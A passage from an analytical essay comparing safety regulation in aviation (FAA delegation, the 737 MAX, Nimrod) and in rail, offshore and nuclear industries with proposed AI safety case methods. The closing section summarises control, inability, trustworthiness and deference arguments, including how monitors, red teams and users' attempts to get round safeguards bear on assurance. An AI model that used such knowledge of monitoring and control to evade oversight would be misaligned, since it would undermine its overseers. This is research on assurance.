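In some of the branches that handled the most complex systems, the ratio was over 30 to 1.

Downer reports that by 1993 the FAA was delegating 90 to 95 per cent of all regulatory activity. The 95 per cent in Mead's testimony comes from an internal FAA study of a single aircraft, the Boeing 747-400, which the agency certified in 1989. Staff estimated that they had delegated 70 to 75 per cent in the early 1980s. These percentages don't show how important the delegated activities were, but some were plainly important. FAA engineers did not understand the 747-400's flight management system, so they let Boeing's designees approve all of it. They also delegated key analyses of ten other systems, including the brakes, although they had kept those analyses for themselves on earlier aircraft.

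Downer thinks more money would not have solved this, because engineers learn much of what they know by working on a design and can't write it all down. An agency that doesn't build aircraft would therefore lack this tacit knowledge. Mead's evidence suggests a more practical explanation. Of the twelve FAA engineers who approved aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles, only one had attended a software course in three years. The share of systems engineers in the Seattle office with at least six years' certification experience fell from 58 per cent in 1987 to about 17 per cent in 1993. The agency had decided it needed 23 in-house specialists but had authorised 11 posts and filled eight.

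One of those specialists told the auditors he had learned from an industry contact that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out crack stoppers, which keep a crack in the fuselage from growing to a dangerous size. The FAA engineer responsible hadn't consulted him because she believed there was no problem. He intervened, and Boeing began reviewing its testing. His account partly supports Downer, since he needed the contact to find out about the omission. But once he knew, he could judge the design himself, on much the same question that had mattered in the Aloha accident.

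So the FAA's dependence was probably partly unavoidable and partly the result of neglect. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), the report behind Mead's testimony, recommended that the agency define a minimum role for its own staff. The FAA issued guidance in 1995 and 1996 on which functions it must keep and how to supervise designees. It also decided it needed 18 specialists, and had hired two more by July 1996.

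### Judging the people who judge the aircraft

Downer calls this arrangement second-order regulation, in which a regulator judges the people who assess a technology, not the technology itself. Designees understand the aircraft better than the FAA does but, unlike the FAA, aren't independent of its manufacturer. The agency therefore vouches for the designees, and the public, which can judge neither, relies on the agency.

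The regulator looks for competence and integrity. One engineer told Downer that a brilliant designee might still be useless if colleagues didn't respect him, and called deciding whom to trust "a totally social question". The Ministry of Defence regulator said that some groups within a single organisation were fine for safety-critical work, while he wouldn't trust others to program a fruit machine. The oil regulator asked contractors not to replace key staff without consulting him. In 1998, the US National Research Council recommended that the FAA put its engineering effort into improving manufacturers' design teams instead of looking for problems in particular designs.

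FAA staff need "interactional expertise" to make such judgements. Collins and Evans use this term for enough fluency to follow a conversation between specialists without being able to do their work. Staff who talk to designees every week hear who is careful, who cuts corners and which parts of a design worry people. Downer admits that this is gossip and nobody could verify or quantify most of it, but he thinks the FAA will probably notice if important engineers seriously doubt a design.

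If this describes the FAA correctly, the agency can't weigh its technical evidence without social evidence. A test report would be less useful to it with the designee's name removed. But Downer's claim that regulators turn a technical problem into a social one makes the two kinds of evidence sound more different than they are. An engineer earns a good reputation partly by producing analyses that turn out to be right. When the FAA trusts her, it relies partly on technical facts about earlier aircraft, which it knows through her colleagues' opinion of her. Her reputation is evidence about the next aircraft only if people can sometimes tell good engineering from bad.

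One limit of this arrangement, according to Downer, is that regulators who ask the recognised experts also accept their idea of what the question is. In aviation, safety has mostly meant preventing crashes, although about 80 per cent of US airline accidents are survivable, meaning that the impact is within human tolerance. Campaigners for smoke hoods and backward-facing seats have therefore made little progress. Downer also objects that the FAA presents certification as an objective check on machines. This prevents the public from debating whether manufacturers and regulators want the same things, which it is quite capable of doing. He concedes that some privacy lets experts make unpopular trade-offs.

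### Shared interests and regulatory capture

The obvious worry about designees is that their loyalties are divided between the FAA and the manufacturers that employ them. Economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago argued in the 1970s that industries tend to dominate the agencies that regulate them, often because the agencies depend on the industries for information. This is called regulatory capture, and several scholars have singled out the FAA as an example. Downer quotes an FAA veteran who said of the industry, "they really own the FAA".

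The usual defence is that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as regulators do. A National Academy of Sciences committee made this argument in 1980, and the GAO repeated it in 2004. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, the DC-10 became notorious and airlines cancelled their options to buy it. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Engineers also told Downer that their own families would fly on the aircraft they built.

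The safety record partly supports this defence. Mead reported that investigators had identified causes for 122 of the accidents between 1983 and 1992 that destroyed an airliner or damaged it beyond economic repair. They attributed 16 to the aircraft's design, systems or structure and 84 to the flight crew. Mead credited manufacturers with most of this record and thought it unclear how much FAA staff added. In 1991 a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand, killing 223 people, after an engine's thrust reverser deployed in flight. Investigators found that neither flight tests nor wind-tunnel tests had verified Boeing's assessment of that failure at high speed, so an FAA engineer who knew enough to ask for such tests might have added a good deal.

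Even when a manufacturer and its passengers both want to prevent crashes, they may not want it equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that a redesign costs $500 million and removes a 2 per cent chance of accidents that would cost the company $20 billion. The expected saving is $400 million, so the redesign loses the company money, though passengers might well want it. Managers who have staked the company on a new model may also care more about a delay this year than about an accident that may never happen. Downer raises similar doubts, pointing out that if interests were perfectly aligned, it would be hard to say why anyone needs certification at all.

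He nevertheless considers the criticism largely moot, because nearly everyone agrees that the FAA has few alternatives to using the manufacturers' experts. But even if the agency has to rely on insiders' knowledge, someone still decides who appoints these experts, who can dismiss them and whether their managers see what they report.

### The aviation paradox

Downer's later work starts from the puzzle that an airliner's critical systems seem to fail only about once in a billion hours of service, although no feasible test could run long enough without a failure to show this. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer explains that such reliability is surprising because every extra nine, such as going from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, requires engineers to understand events ten times as rare. This makes it likelier that something they have overlooked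 will matter.

*From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) summarises his solution as recursive practice and design stability. Airliners fly a great many hours, and the industry investigates their failures and near misses and corrects the problems it finds. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, often passing over materials and layouts that seem better in theory, so most of what engineers learned from earlier aircraft still applies to new ones.

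Nuclear reactors have much less operating experience than airliners. The world's roughly 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011 amount to about 131 million hours. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would match that in under nine years. Each reactor hour is also weaker evidence if reactors differ more from one another than airliners do. Long service with a stable design can establish a reliability that testing alone can't, so Downer, in *Rational Accidents*, distinguishes airliners from reactors and other potentially catastrophic technologies.

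Hayes and Skogstad point out that this is not the conventional view. Other writers in the industry credit certification, compliance with rules and redundant parts. Airliners have had all of these for decades, so their safety record can't show which mattered most.

Assessors still have to ask about people even when an aircraft has a long service record. The record applies to a new aircraft only if that aircraft is similar enough to the old one, and Downer says that no rule can perfectly define a "light modification". Manufacturers have a financial reason to describe a change as light. Downer also says that the habits that make the record useful, such as accepting blame for failures and turning down attractive innovations, involve judgements that outsiders can never fully audit.

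### The Boeing 737 MAX

The original 737 entered service in the 1960s. *Boeing 737 Max*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, describes the MAX as a fourth-generation descendant of that aircraft rather than a radically new design. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could move part of the tail to push the nose down. Several technical assumptions about it failed:

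- MCAS took its reading of the aircraft's angle from one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation as a familiar problem and respond within about four seconds.
- Its engineers checked this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but they didn't simulate the broken sensor. In the accidents, the same broken sensor also set off a stall warning and misleading alerts about speed and height, so the pilots faced a much more confusing situation than the test had created.

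The US National Transportation Safety Board explained the gap in the simulator tests in September 2019. A reviewer who knew nothing about Boeing's finances could have found it by comparing the test plan with a list of a failed sensor's other effects. Calling the crashes pilot error would also have meant accepting the four-second assumption, which is a reason for caution about the 84 accidents in Mead's figures that investigators blamed on flight crews.

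The final report by the Democratic majority staff of the US House transportation committee, published in 2020, describes several organisational and economic facts that help to explain why nobody corrected the assumptions. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without putting pilots through simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the agency did not hear about it. Boeing later gave MCAS much more power to move the tail, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change.

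The system of delegation had also changed since the period Downer mostly describes. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit and selected and managed its members. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they complained about it.

One early commentary, *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019), blamed the FAA for deferring to Boeing and lacking the expertise to detect design failures. But one official inquiry, by a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary, concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue.

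Downer expected the FAA to hear about serious doubts, but in the case of the MAX it didn't. His defenders can say that the FAA was doing second-order regulation badly, because it no longer chose each designee itself and designees had more to fear from speaking up. That is a fair description, but it could excuse any failure, much as people defended the risk calculations after Fukushima by blaming poor compliance. A case would count against second-order regulation itself only if the regulator knew its designees well, had good grounds to trust them and still missed a fault that an outsider could have found in the file. The MAX doesn't meet the first two conditions.

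The case counts more heavily against the claim that regulators can't judge the technology themselves. Downer himself describes the MAX's design faults as avoidable, unlike the hidden weakness in the Aloha fuselage. An FAA engineer without years of experience inside Boeing could have asked what would happen if the single sensor failed, provided she had an accurate description of MCAS and enough time and authority to pursue the question.

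In December 2020 Congress strengthened both kinds of check. It required the FAA to approve the individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit, and to validate assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating approval of a critical design feature. With the second requirement, Congress returned a technical question to the agency because of what lawmakers had learned about an organisation.

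In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, apparently because someone had left out its bolts. Downer treats this as evidence about decisions that nobody outside Boeing can see, since a company that fails to secure bolts is unlikely to be making difficult long-term choices well. He also warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples. An assessor can learn something from missing bolts about how a factory manages its work, but less about whether the company's software engineers chose the right assumptions.

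### AI in aviation, and models that don't stay the same

Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts in aviation safety, AI or both about how AI might affect the way aviation assures safety. Half worked in the public sector and eight were in Europe. European and US regulators currently confine AI to systems that aren't safety-critical, and they don't allow it to learn in flight. A manufacturer can use new flight data to improve the software, but must then have it certified again. In effect, the rules impose the design stability that Downer considers essential.

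Several interviewees expected AI to make certification harder. One described manufacturers who spend five years researching and testing a component and then don't want to change it, and feared that AI suppliers would keep releasing new versions before anyone could assess how the last one had performed in service. Another said that every round of training could create new hazards. Most thought that some form of certification would still be possible, perhaps by constraining what the AI can output or by treating it like any other component with a measurable failure rate. One doubted that it makes sense to certify a system in advance if its behaviour is meant to change.

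The same sceptic questioned the line between safety-critical systems and other systems. Pilots are not supposed to use some uncertified displays as their main source of information, but they do anyway because those displays are more attractive. Whether a display is safety-critical therefore depends partly on how pilots use it, and an engineer who classified it from the design documents alone could get it wrong.

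Interviews are a good way to learn about such habits, but they can't show how common or dangerous the habits are. Hayes and Skogstad acknowledge that ten people are too few to compare specialisms or countries. They also sorted the answers into five categories from an existing framework (structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural), so finding risks in all five is not very surprising. Most of their interviewees described aviation safety in terms of rules and certification, whereas Downer's engineers stressed judgement and trust. Each group may have been describing its work accurately, or giving the version it preferred. Researchers would have to watch people certify an aircraft to learn which account fits.

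Interviews also cannot show whether second-order judgements are reliable. A regulator may sincerely believe that he can spot a careless engineer, but nobody in these studies checked whether designees with good reputations approved fewer faulty systems. Aviation is an unusual industry to generalise from because it has few large manufacturers, a settled engineering profession and accidents that are hard to hide.

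General-purpose AI models have much less stable designs, because developers may replace them within months. They can still accumulate a lot of experience. A model that handles ten million conversations a day will handle about 1.8 billion in six months, which provides a great deal of evidence about failures that are frequent enough to show up and obvious enough for someone to report. But that evidence is hard to apply to the next model. If earlier models never carried out a network attack because they weren't able to, their clean record is almost no evidence about a successor that may be able to.

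Developers could make more of the record carry over to new models by keeping some parts fixed, such as the monitoring software. Otherwise, the organisation may be the most stable thing to study. A testing team that has examined ten successive models has a record that an assessor could use to estimate its miss rate, even if no single model stayed in use for long. Second-order evidence would then have a larger role in AI than in aviation, where an assessor can also look at decades of service. But the estimate applies to the next model only if the team keeps roughly the same people, methods and time to work.

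## How safety rules in established industries divide the evidence

Regulators and standards bodies in older industries have rules for what a developer must document about its staff and what it must document about its equipment. These rules show how practitioners separated social from technical evidence when they had to.

### Railway signalling

EN 50129 is the European standard for electronic railway signalling systems. The latest edition, published in Britain as BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), keeps separate headings for quality management, safety management and the technical safety report. The main changes from the 2018 edition concern tests, tools and cybersecurity.

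Under the 2018 text, which NEN (2018) published in the Netherlands, a safety case has six parts. The first defines the system, the fifth covers other safety cases that it relies on, and the sixth gives the conclusion. The evidence is in the three parts between them:

- The quality management report shows how the supplier controls its work, including purchasing, inspection, staff training and audits.
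- The safety management report covers who held which role, how they recorded hazards, and how they checked the design and the tests.
- The technical safety report explains why the design is safe, using calculations, test results and analyses of what happens when parts fail.

The 2003 edition, published in Slovenia by SIST (2003), already had these three headings.

This division doesn't match the line between technical and social evidence, even though the standard reserves the term "technical evidence" for the third report. The safety management report covers whether the test cases were adequate, which is a technical question, and the technical report covers the skills of people with access to the equipment. In the running example, the scores would go into the technical report and the check on tasks and elicitation into the safety management report.

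The division reflects a difference between two kinds of failure. Random failures happen when hardware wears out or breaks, and engineers can calculate their frequency from component data. Systematic failures come from human errors in specifying, designing, making or maintaining the system, and the standard treats their frequency as impossible to calculate. It assigns each safety function a level from 1 to 4 according to how dependable it must be, and sets out suitable working methods for each level. The distinction between random and systematic failures is principled, but it doesn't separate technical from social evidence. A mistaken specification, for example, is a technical fault with a human cause, and the technical report must also describe the design's defences against such faults.

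The standard separates the documents but doesn't assign them to separate reviewers. An independent safety assessor from outside the project team judges whether the supplier followed the standard, whether its safety process worked properly and whether the system is fit for its purpose. The assessor may interview staff, audit their work, watch tests and inspect equipment. SINTEF's *Safety Assessment Report for the STM DK* (2019), on a Danish train-control module, covers the parts of the safety case in turn, including the quality management report. In Ireland, guidance from the railway regulator, CRR, required an expert in safety management systems to review a project's whole safety case.

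Several rules protect the reviewers' independence. Designers may not verify or validate their own work, and at levels 3 and 4 the validator may not report to the project manager. A draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the standard behind the British edition, defines independence of roles as freedom from involvement in the same "intellectual, commercial or management entity". But the 2018 edition lets the independent assessor work for the supplier, provided she is outside the project team and doesn't report to its manager, so her employer may still lose money if she delays the project.

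Acceptance requires both effective quality management and effective safety management, so a bad finding about either can block it however good the technical results are. Such a finding doesn't change the calculated failure rates. The requirement is easy to apply when management is clearly inadequate, but it gives less guidance when a team with good procedures skipped one review. The assessor can propose extra conditions on how the railway uses the system, but has to decide for herself how much the skipped review matters.

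The standard also allows engineers to use some equipment, such as a commercial display or power supply, without evidence of how carefully its manufacturer worked. For each dangerous way the equipment could fail, engineers can show that the failure isn't credible, supply the full safety demonstration themselves, or add external protection that detects the failure and puts the system into a safe state in time. If the protection works, the manufacturer's working habits no longer matter for that failure. They still matter for any failure that nobody identified, and an assessor also has to ask how carefully somebody built the protection.

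Some technical claims depend on what other people will do later. The supplier has to write down those actions as application conditions, link each condition to a hazard and name who must meet it. For the early 737s, such a condition could have specified how cold the factory had to keep its glue tape. According to the standard, people may wrongly believe they have met a condition, so someone still has to check that each one is met.

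### Offshore platforms and nuclear plants

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and fitted a metal plate in its place. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump, which leaked. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that staff had not been following the permit system that should have warned the night shift. He also thought a government inspection in June 1988 had been too superficial to be much of a test of the platform's safety.

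Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case that included its safety management system. Regulations followed in 1992, and a 2015 version now covers most British offshore installations. In a single safety case, an operator has to show that its management system is adequate, that it has arranged audits, and that it has identified and controlled the hazards that could cause a major accident. The regulator must accept the safety case before the installation can operate. Independent verifiers also check the safety-critical equipment.

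The regulator can reject a case for poor management alone. A management finding can also undermine a technical figure. Suppose a risk analysis puts the chance of starting an incomplete pump at one in 10,000 restarts, because two people must sign a permit first. If an audit finds that people often sign without looking, the analysis no longer supports that figure or the predicted number of leaks. Putting the audit arrangements and the risk analysis in the same case makes the connection easier to notice, but the auditor and the analyst may be different people who never compare findings.

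The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities*, which guides its inspectors. The 2014 edition, revised in 2020, covers leadership, organisational capability, decision-making and learning as well as engineering. Inspectors with different specialisms examine these subjects. Some organisational evidence is outside the safety case, because a separate licence condition requires operators to keep adequate staff and funding and to control changes to their organisation.

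The nuclear principles are most explicit about management and technical evidence where safety depends on software. They call for evidence of excellent production, including good design practice, quality management and testing. They also call for people independent of the supplier to check the finished software and assess the testing programme. If inspectors find weaknesses in the production process, they expect the operator to compensate with measures suited to those weaknesses.

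When inspectors find a problem in a supplier's process, they change which technical evidence they require. If the supplier's reviewers lacked independence, for example, an outside team might analyse the code again. This is more precise than rejecting the system, and more useful than lowering confidence in it by some vague amount. But it works only if inspectors can tell what sort of fault the problem is likely to have caused. They may be able to do this for a skipped code review, but a general fear of speaking up could hide almost any fault.

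### Separating the safety argument from the reasons to believe it

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed the confidence argument in 2011. Unlike all these rules, it divides a safety case by each statement's role in the argument, not by whether the statement concerns people or equipment.

Separating the two arguments lets readers follow a hazard through to the measure that controls it without stopping to read about the testers' qualifications. It also helps them see what a statement is for. A statement that the maintenance staff are experienced, for example, may mean that experienced staff prevent a hazard or that their records are reliable, and these claims need different evidence. Missing reasons are also easier to find because the points that link the two arguments are marked.

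However, a hazard that the author forgot doesn't appear in the safety argument, so it has no marked points. Checking every reason in the confidence argument won't reveal it unless the author has separately argued that the list of hazards is complete.

A problem can also go unnoticed when it affects many points slightly. Suppose a case relies on ten test results, each with a 5 per cent chance of being unsound. Each risk may look tolerable, but the chance that all ten results are sound could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if at most one result could be unsound at a time, and 95 per cent if the only threat were a single cause, such as a faulty test machine, that would make all ten unsound. Ten separate confidence arguments can't show which figure is closer, so someone still has to look for shared causes.

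Some facts belong in both the safety argument and the confidence argument. A crew that ignores permits may start a pump that isn't safe to use, which is a hazard, and may also leave false maintenance records, which make the evidence less trustworthy. An author who includes the crew's behaviour in only one argument may overlook the other problem.

Some safety engineers have suggested using the standard "as confident as reasonably practicable" to decide which gaps in confidence an author may leave open. The standard adapts a test that British law applies to risk.

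### How the law treats cost

British law requires many employers and operators to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". The usual authority on the phrase is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board objected to the cost of supporting every roadway. The Court of Appeal decided against it, and Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

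In its simplest form, the test allows an owner to reject a measure when

*C* > *D* × Δ*p* × *H*,

where *C* is what the measure costs, Δ*p* is how much it lowers the chance of an accident, *H* is the harm in money terms, and *D* is a factor greater than one that represents gross disproportion. The courts have never fixed *D*. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, mentions factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, and of 2 to 10 for risks to the public.

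Suppose that a plant has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do £1 billion of harm, and that a new valve would halve that chance for 20 years. The expected saving is £1 million. Multiplying by a factor of 3 gives a limit of £3 million, and the owner should fit the valve unless it costs more than that. Organisational evidence, such as an inspection showing that poor maintenance has raised the chance of an accident to one in 1,000, would change the answer by changing the estimate of risk. If the valve would still halve the chance, the limit would rise to £30 million.

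The test considers what a measure costs, but HSE guidance excludes the company's ability to pay for it. A company in financial trouble therefore can't use its losses as a reason to accept more risk.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what "adequate protection" of the public requires, but it may when it considers improvements beyond that level. A federal appeals court held this in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), when it struck down a 1985 rule on when the Commission could order changes to existing plants. The Commission rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version in 1989 without requiring a precise definition of adequate protection.

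How well this protects the public depends on how well the Commission judges what is adequate. Someone who thinks a measure is too expensive can argue instead that plants are already safe enough without it. The Commission can also change what it considers adequate. After the Fukushima accident, it ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, reasoning that adequate protection required it. The plants had not changed, but the accident had given the Commission reason to reassess them.

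The British and American tests both concern the cost of making a system safer or, in Jeffrey's terms, the losses and benefits that determine how probable safety has to be. A shortage of money can also weaken the evidence, which affects the probability itself. An operator could pay for every reasonably practicable valve and still rush the trials that show whether the valves work.

EN 50129 deals with both, though not under a heading for money. In exceptional cases, a supplier modifying existing equipment may use old versions of technical standards if following the latest ones would cost disproportionately more. The supplier must give its reasons in the technical safety report, so the technical file includes an economic argument. A validator must also record and justify any departure from the validation plan. If a team planned two weeks of tests and stopped after two days, the report should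 show this without anyone needing to see the budget. If managers allowed only two days from the start, there is no departure to record, and the assessor has to judge whether the plan was adequate.

### The Nimrod safety case

The RAF's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's report for the government, concluded that escaping fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct in a bay beside one of the tanks. The danger came from design changes made over several decades. Engineers had added ducts in the late 1970s and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in 1989.

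BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft to find dangers like this one, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE's reports left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and for many of them recommended only further work. At a meeting with its customer in the summer of 2004, BAE did not disclose how much work was unfinished and gave the impression that the task was complete. QinetiQ's staff hadn't read the reports properly but did not object, and the Nimrod team accepted the work.

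The analysts considered fire in the bay but rated fuel leaks there as improbable. An RAF board of inquiry later used the fleet's fault records to estimate about 40 fuel leaks a year. Someone with those records could have challenged the rating without knowing anything about BAE or its contract. Similarly, anyone who counted the open hazards would have known the safety case was unfinished.

Facts about the people involved explain why nobody did this. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork. But that was weaker evidence than an airliner's record, because the Nimrod had acquired new equipment and its crews were refuelling in the air more often.

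BAE's analysts also had a deadline of the end of August 2004, and the company wanted the ministry to accept their work. Haddon-Cave described years of cuts and reorganisation within the ministry, including a target to reduce the cost of military logistics by 20 per cent. A former senior RAF officer told him that getting ahead had once depended on managing airworthiness well, but by 2004 it depended on managing the budget.

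It is hard to tell how much the cuts contributed. Other aircraft teams worked under the same target, so comparing their safety cases with the Nimrod's would help to separate the effect of the budget from the effect of one badly run project. An assessor in 2004 could still have taken the deadline as a reason to read the full list of hazards instead of trusting the presentation. Once she had read the list, the deadline would have added little to her assessment, because 40 per cent of the hazards were plainly open.

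The presence of an independent adviser should also have counted for less than it appeared to. QinetiQ was organisationally independent because it was a separate company, but an assessor would have had to ask what its staff had read to know whether its approval meant anything.

### Leveson's objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson thinks bad practice is only part of the problem with safety cases. In her slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that someone can always construct a case that a system is safe, whether or not it is. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove safety notice the evidence for it and interpret doubtful evidence favourably. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work, and that most of those she has seen in the safety literature are wrong. She concludes that regulators shouldn't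 certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety.

The Nimrod fits her description of confirmation bias well, since the people involved began by assuming that the aircraft was safe. But she overstates the investigation's findings when she writes that it placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave blamed the organisations and individuals who produced the Nimrod safety case, and he thought a competent one would have prevented the loss. His review made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They kept the method but renamed it "Risk Case". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that these new cases should be succinct, proportionate and "home-grown", among other things. It also notes that the military had introduced its safety case regime only in 2002.

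Defenders of safety cases had noticed the same faults before the review. In 2008 Tim Kelly, who worked on the split between safety and confidence arguments, described the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a known weakness because redesigning the system would be too expensive or politically awkward. Defenders reply that a developer with something to sell will be tempted to do this under any system of approval, including one based on checklists. A written argument at least exposes the reasoning to critics. Without one, the regulator still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, but other people can't see how it does so.

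This shows that confirmation bias isn't unique to safety cases, but it doesn't show that safety cases reduce it. A written argument helps only if a capable critic reads it and has the authority to reject it. In Leveson's alternative, analysts look for ways the system could cause harm. They succeed when they find a problem, whereas someone writing a safety case still has to deal with it. A regulator could combine the two methods by paying a separate team to write the case against the system.

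Leveson also objects to dividing the evidence. She regards safety as a property of a whole system, so software can't be certified as safe apart from the equipment and people around it. Her method models managers, operators and machines as parts of one structure, each controlling and receiving information from others. She reports that an analysis of a US missile-defence system found so many ways the system might launch by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. The result is impressive, but Leveson invented the method, and finding more scenarios helps only if enough of them are realistic. The result also doesn't show how much the management part of her model contributed, since flaws such as missing cases in the software and awkward timing are technical.

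### Whether the industries differ by convention or by hazard

The rules differ between industries partly because the hazards do. A signalling supplier may sell the same product to many railways, so its safety case covers the supplier's management and states the conditions that whoever runs the equipment must meet. An offshore safety case covers a particular installation with a crew living on it, where the operator's management affects the danger every day. Applying the signalling rules to a platform, or the offshore rules to a signal component, would leave out something important.

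But rules can also require different evidence for the same hazard. From the mid-1980s, operators of large chemical plants on land had to give the British authorities safety reports that included information about their management. Operators of offshore platforms handling similar oil and gas had no equivalent duty until 1992, after the Piper Alpha disaster, although safety offshore had depended on management just as much before then. Cullen's inquiry into the disaster gave lawmakers a stronger reason to act, but the rules on land show that they could have acted sooner.

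Railways have used more than one classification too. Appicharla (2023) recalls in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* that researchers working on British railways in the 1990s listed sixteen factors that can lead to accidents. The list includes design and materials alongside staff attitudes, training and supervision, and has no technical category like the one in EN 50129. The researchers wanted to find weaknesses before an accident, while EN 50129 specifies documents for approving equipment. This difference in purpose explains the two classifications better than any difference in hazards.

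Nuclear power provides the clearest comparison of how regulators treat cost. Sizewell B in England derives from an American design that also operates in Kansas and Missouri. British regulators ask whether the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to its safety benefit, while US regulators must first decide what protection is adequate without considering cost. The physics is much the same, so a difference in the hazard can't explain the different rules. The two systems may be closer in practice, because British regulators also treat some risks as unacceptable at almost any price. Both countries limit how far cost can justify accepting a risk, but they set and word that limit differently.

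In all three industries, good test results can't make up for a lack of evidence about management when a failure would be serious. But the industries borrowed from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the rule is principled than if each had reached it independently. British regulators have worked across several of them, and EN 50129 follows a general standard for safety-related electronics. The limits of testing are a better reason for the rule, and they apply equally to a signal, a platform and a reactor.

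## How AI safety case methods handle organisational and economic factors

Frontier AI has no settled equivalent of EN 50129 specifying which facts about the developer a safety case must contain, so researchers have proposed their own methods. The field started from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) and work by Buhl and colleagues. Goemans and colleagues then developed a template for one kind of argument, that a model lacks a cyber ability. Safety engineers at the University of York have responded with two broader proposals. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structure that runs from ethics down to individual models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Ibrahim Habli wrote with Shaun Feakins and Phillip Morgan, criticises the earlier AI work and sketches a different safety case.

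| Method | Top claim | Main branches | Where facts about the developer go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | The AI systems, with the people and software around them, are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Unacceptable outcomes, then the parts of the system that might cause them | Assumptions that the developer must justify, and a claim about the testers' ability |
| Buhl and colleagues | The system is safe enough in a stated setting | In their example, dangerous abilities that the system must lack | Supporting evidence, a separate company policy, and the review process |
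| Goemans and colleagues | The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed | Known and new kinds of attack, then scenarios, tasks and tests | Evidence and defeaters at many of the lower steps |
| Habli and colleagues | Benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed | Ethical principles, then the whole system, then its models | The system's setting, claims about transparency, and confidence arguments |
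| *Clear, Compelling Arguments* | The system does not lead to catastrophic impact | Hazardous events, each controlled during development, deployment and later use | Decisions recorded at each stage |

None of the five methods has a main branch for the developer's deadlines, revenue or competitors. All of them include organisational evidence, but an assessor treats it differently depending on where it appears. If good testing, for example, is a branch of the argument, the top claim fails without it. If it is an assumption, the assessor may accept it on little evidence. If it belongs to a confidence argument, it changes how strongly the assessor believes another part of the argument.

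### The two starting points

Clymer and colleagues want developers to assess a "macrosystem" of AI models, ordinary software and humans. Their example is OpenAI's collection of millions of copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who reviewed flagged outputs. If those contractors are too tired to read carefully, the developer has to deal with the problem much as it would deal with a faulty filter, because both are part of the system. The employees who tested the model before launch are not part of the macrosystem, so their tiredness would affect the evidence about the system rather than the system itself.

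Clymer and colleagues require the developer to justify its assumptions about the deployment in a separate step, before analysing how the models behave. For example, the developer might assume that outsiders cannot steal the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and that companies allowed to retrain the model will obey the terms of service. Whether these assumptions hold depends heavily on what organisations do.

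The rest of the case uses four kinds of argument, which they illustrate by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. He may be an infant (inability), or in jail (control), or someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm may say that the diamond is safe (deference). Each makes an assessor ask about different people:

- Inability depends on the testers, who must have found what the model can do.
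- Control depends on the testers too, and also on the staff who keep the restrictions working.
- Trustworthiness depends on whether the evaluators tried as hard as users will. Twenty testers working 100 hours each spend 2,000 hours looking for ways round a safeguard. A million users who each try for one minute spend nearly 17,000.
- Deference depends on the adviser, which in this case is another AI system. It is close to Downer's second-order regulation.

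Clymer and colleagues' inability argument, which holds that an AI system isn't capable of causing the harm in question, includes the claim that the red team, the people looking for ways to cause harm, is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. To defend this claim, a developer must work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how badly they want to succeed. An argument that looks purely technical therefore depends partly on organisational evidence.

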